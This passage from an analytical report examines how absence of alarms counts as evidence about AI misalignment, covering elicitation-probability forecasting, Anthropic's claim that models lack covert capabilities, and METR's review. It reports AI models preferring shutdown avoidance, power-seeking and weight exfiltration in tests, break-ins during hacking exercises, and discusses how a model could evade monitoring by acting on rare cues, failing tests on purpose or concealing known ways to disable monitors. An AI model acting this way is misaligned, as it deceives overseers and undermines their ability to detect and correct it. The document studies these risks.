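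Suppose the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5. On a straight line, it keeps shrinking by the same factor of 5/6 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, and reaches about 2.4 at one prompt in 10 million. The worst prompt in the running example's 10 million weekly sessions would then have about a 0.4% chance of producing the behaviour, although a test on 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly not have elicited it.

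Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, and asked it to choose between a misaligned action and a harmless one. The misaligned actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. When no system prompt in the smaller sample made the model prefer the misaligned action, their forecasts of how many would do so were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method.

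Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use, to see how close a model is coming to some unwanted behaviour. This could help a developer whose record shows no alarms, because near misses can give a warning before any act occurs.

The method would be hard to apply to the acts discussed here. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to 520 million sessions would require a forecast across almost six. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does as an agent. To measure a small probability, researchers must either calculate it from the model's output probabilities, which is practical for a specific short answer, or run the same prompt many times, which is very expensive if each run takes an agent hours.

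They also assumed that real prompts would resemble the test prompts, and the summer's incidents show how much can depend on that assumption. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke the model, so this figure is not a rate for ordinary use. Better statistics on the earlier tests would hardly have helped, because none of them included this situation.

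### Anthropic's Claim 1

Anthropic's August report makes more ambitious use of the absence of alarms as evidence. Its Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has not seen severe, widespread misalignment in its earlier models, and it takes this as a sign that there was none, because misaligned models that were bad at hiding would have been noticed. In terms of Bayes' rule, Claim 1 is a reason to think that P(silence | tendency) is low. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

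The idea already appeared in the April update, where Anthropic said it did not believe Mythos Preview's deception abilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence".

The evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests. Mowshowitz summarises it as showing that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively. Acting selectively includes misbehaving only very rarely, which Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists as a separate test. This ability matters because copies that cannot confer would each have to decide alone whether to act, with a very small probability of doing so. A model that can't control such a small probability would tend to act too often and give itself away. But a model wouldn't need this ability if it acted only on a rare cue, such as finding a particular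 password, because the cue itself would keep the rate low.

Tests like these are better evidence than an absence of alarms, because they give the model a reason to try to hide something and show how well it does. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. He objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise a test and hide them. Anthropic also worries that it could be wrong about this. The same doubt applies to another of Anthropic's findings. There are some simple ways to disable the monitoring system, which Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not mention when asked to guess its most important weaknesses. A model that had found them and meant to use them would have had good reason to leave them out.

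The tests still provide some evidence. To fail them on purpose, a model would have to keep its written reasoning from revealing that it was holding back, which takes some covert ability. But this takes less ability than a long campaign of sabotage, so a model could in principle fail the tests deliberately before anyone had seen it attempt such a campaign.

Anthropic argues that if its models were badly misbehaving, its monitoring would reveal it. Mowshowitz's other objection is to this argument, and it doesn't depend on the models having hidden abilities. He asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" and points to the hacking tests with unintended internet access, which Anthropic examined only after OpenAI's disclosure.

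The rule of three can also be applied to Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic knows of four break-ins and noticed none of them at the time. With so few cases, the exact formula is better than 3/n. It gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, on the chance that Anthropic would have promptly noticed such an incident, though the true chance may have been far lower. This limit applies to the monitoring of tests before the summer, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

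These incidents don't refute Claim 1, because the models didn't try to hide what they were doing. But they show that Claim 1 is not enough to support the conclusion Anthropic draws from it. A record without alarms is reassuring only if models are bad at hiding and somebody is looking in the right place. After reading the report, Mowshowitz was slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

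### What METR made of an earlier silence

METR, an outside reviewer, had raised a similar problem in the spring about Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report claimed, among other things, that its alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring and outside testing, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the assessment was. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. Using the same reasoning as capture-recapture, but without the arithmetic, it inferred that there might be similar behaviours that nobody had detected.

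METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents". Weeks of public use without major incidents are good evidence that a model doesn't often do conspicuous damage, but much weaker evidence about acts that victims don't notice or can't trace to an AI. When METR finished its review, nobody at Anthropic knew about the January break-in by an early version of the same model. The break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use.
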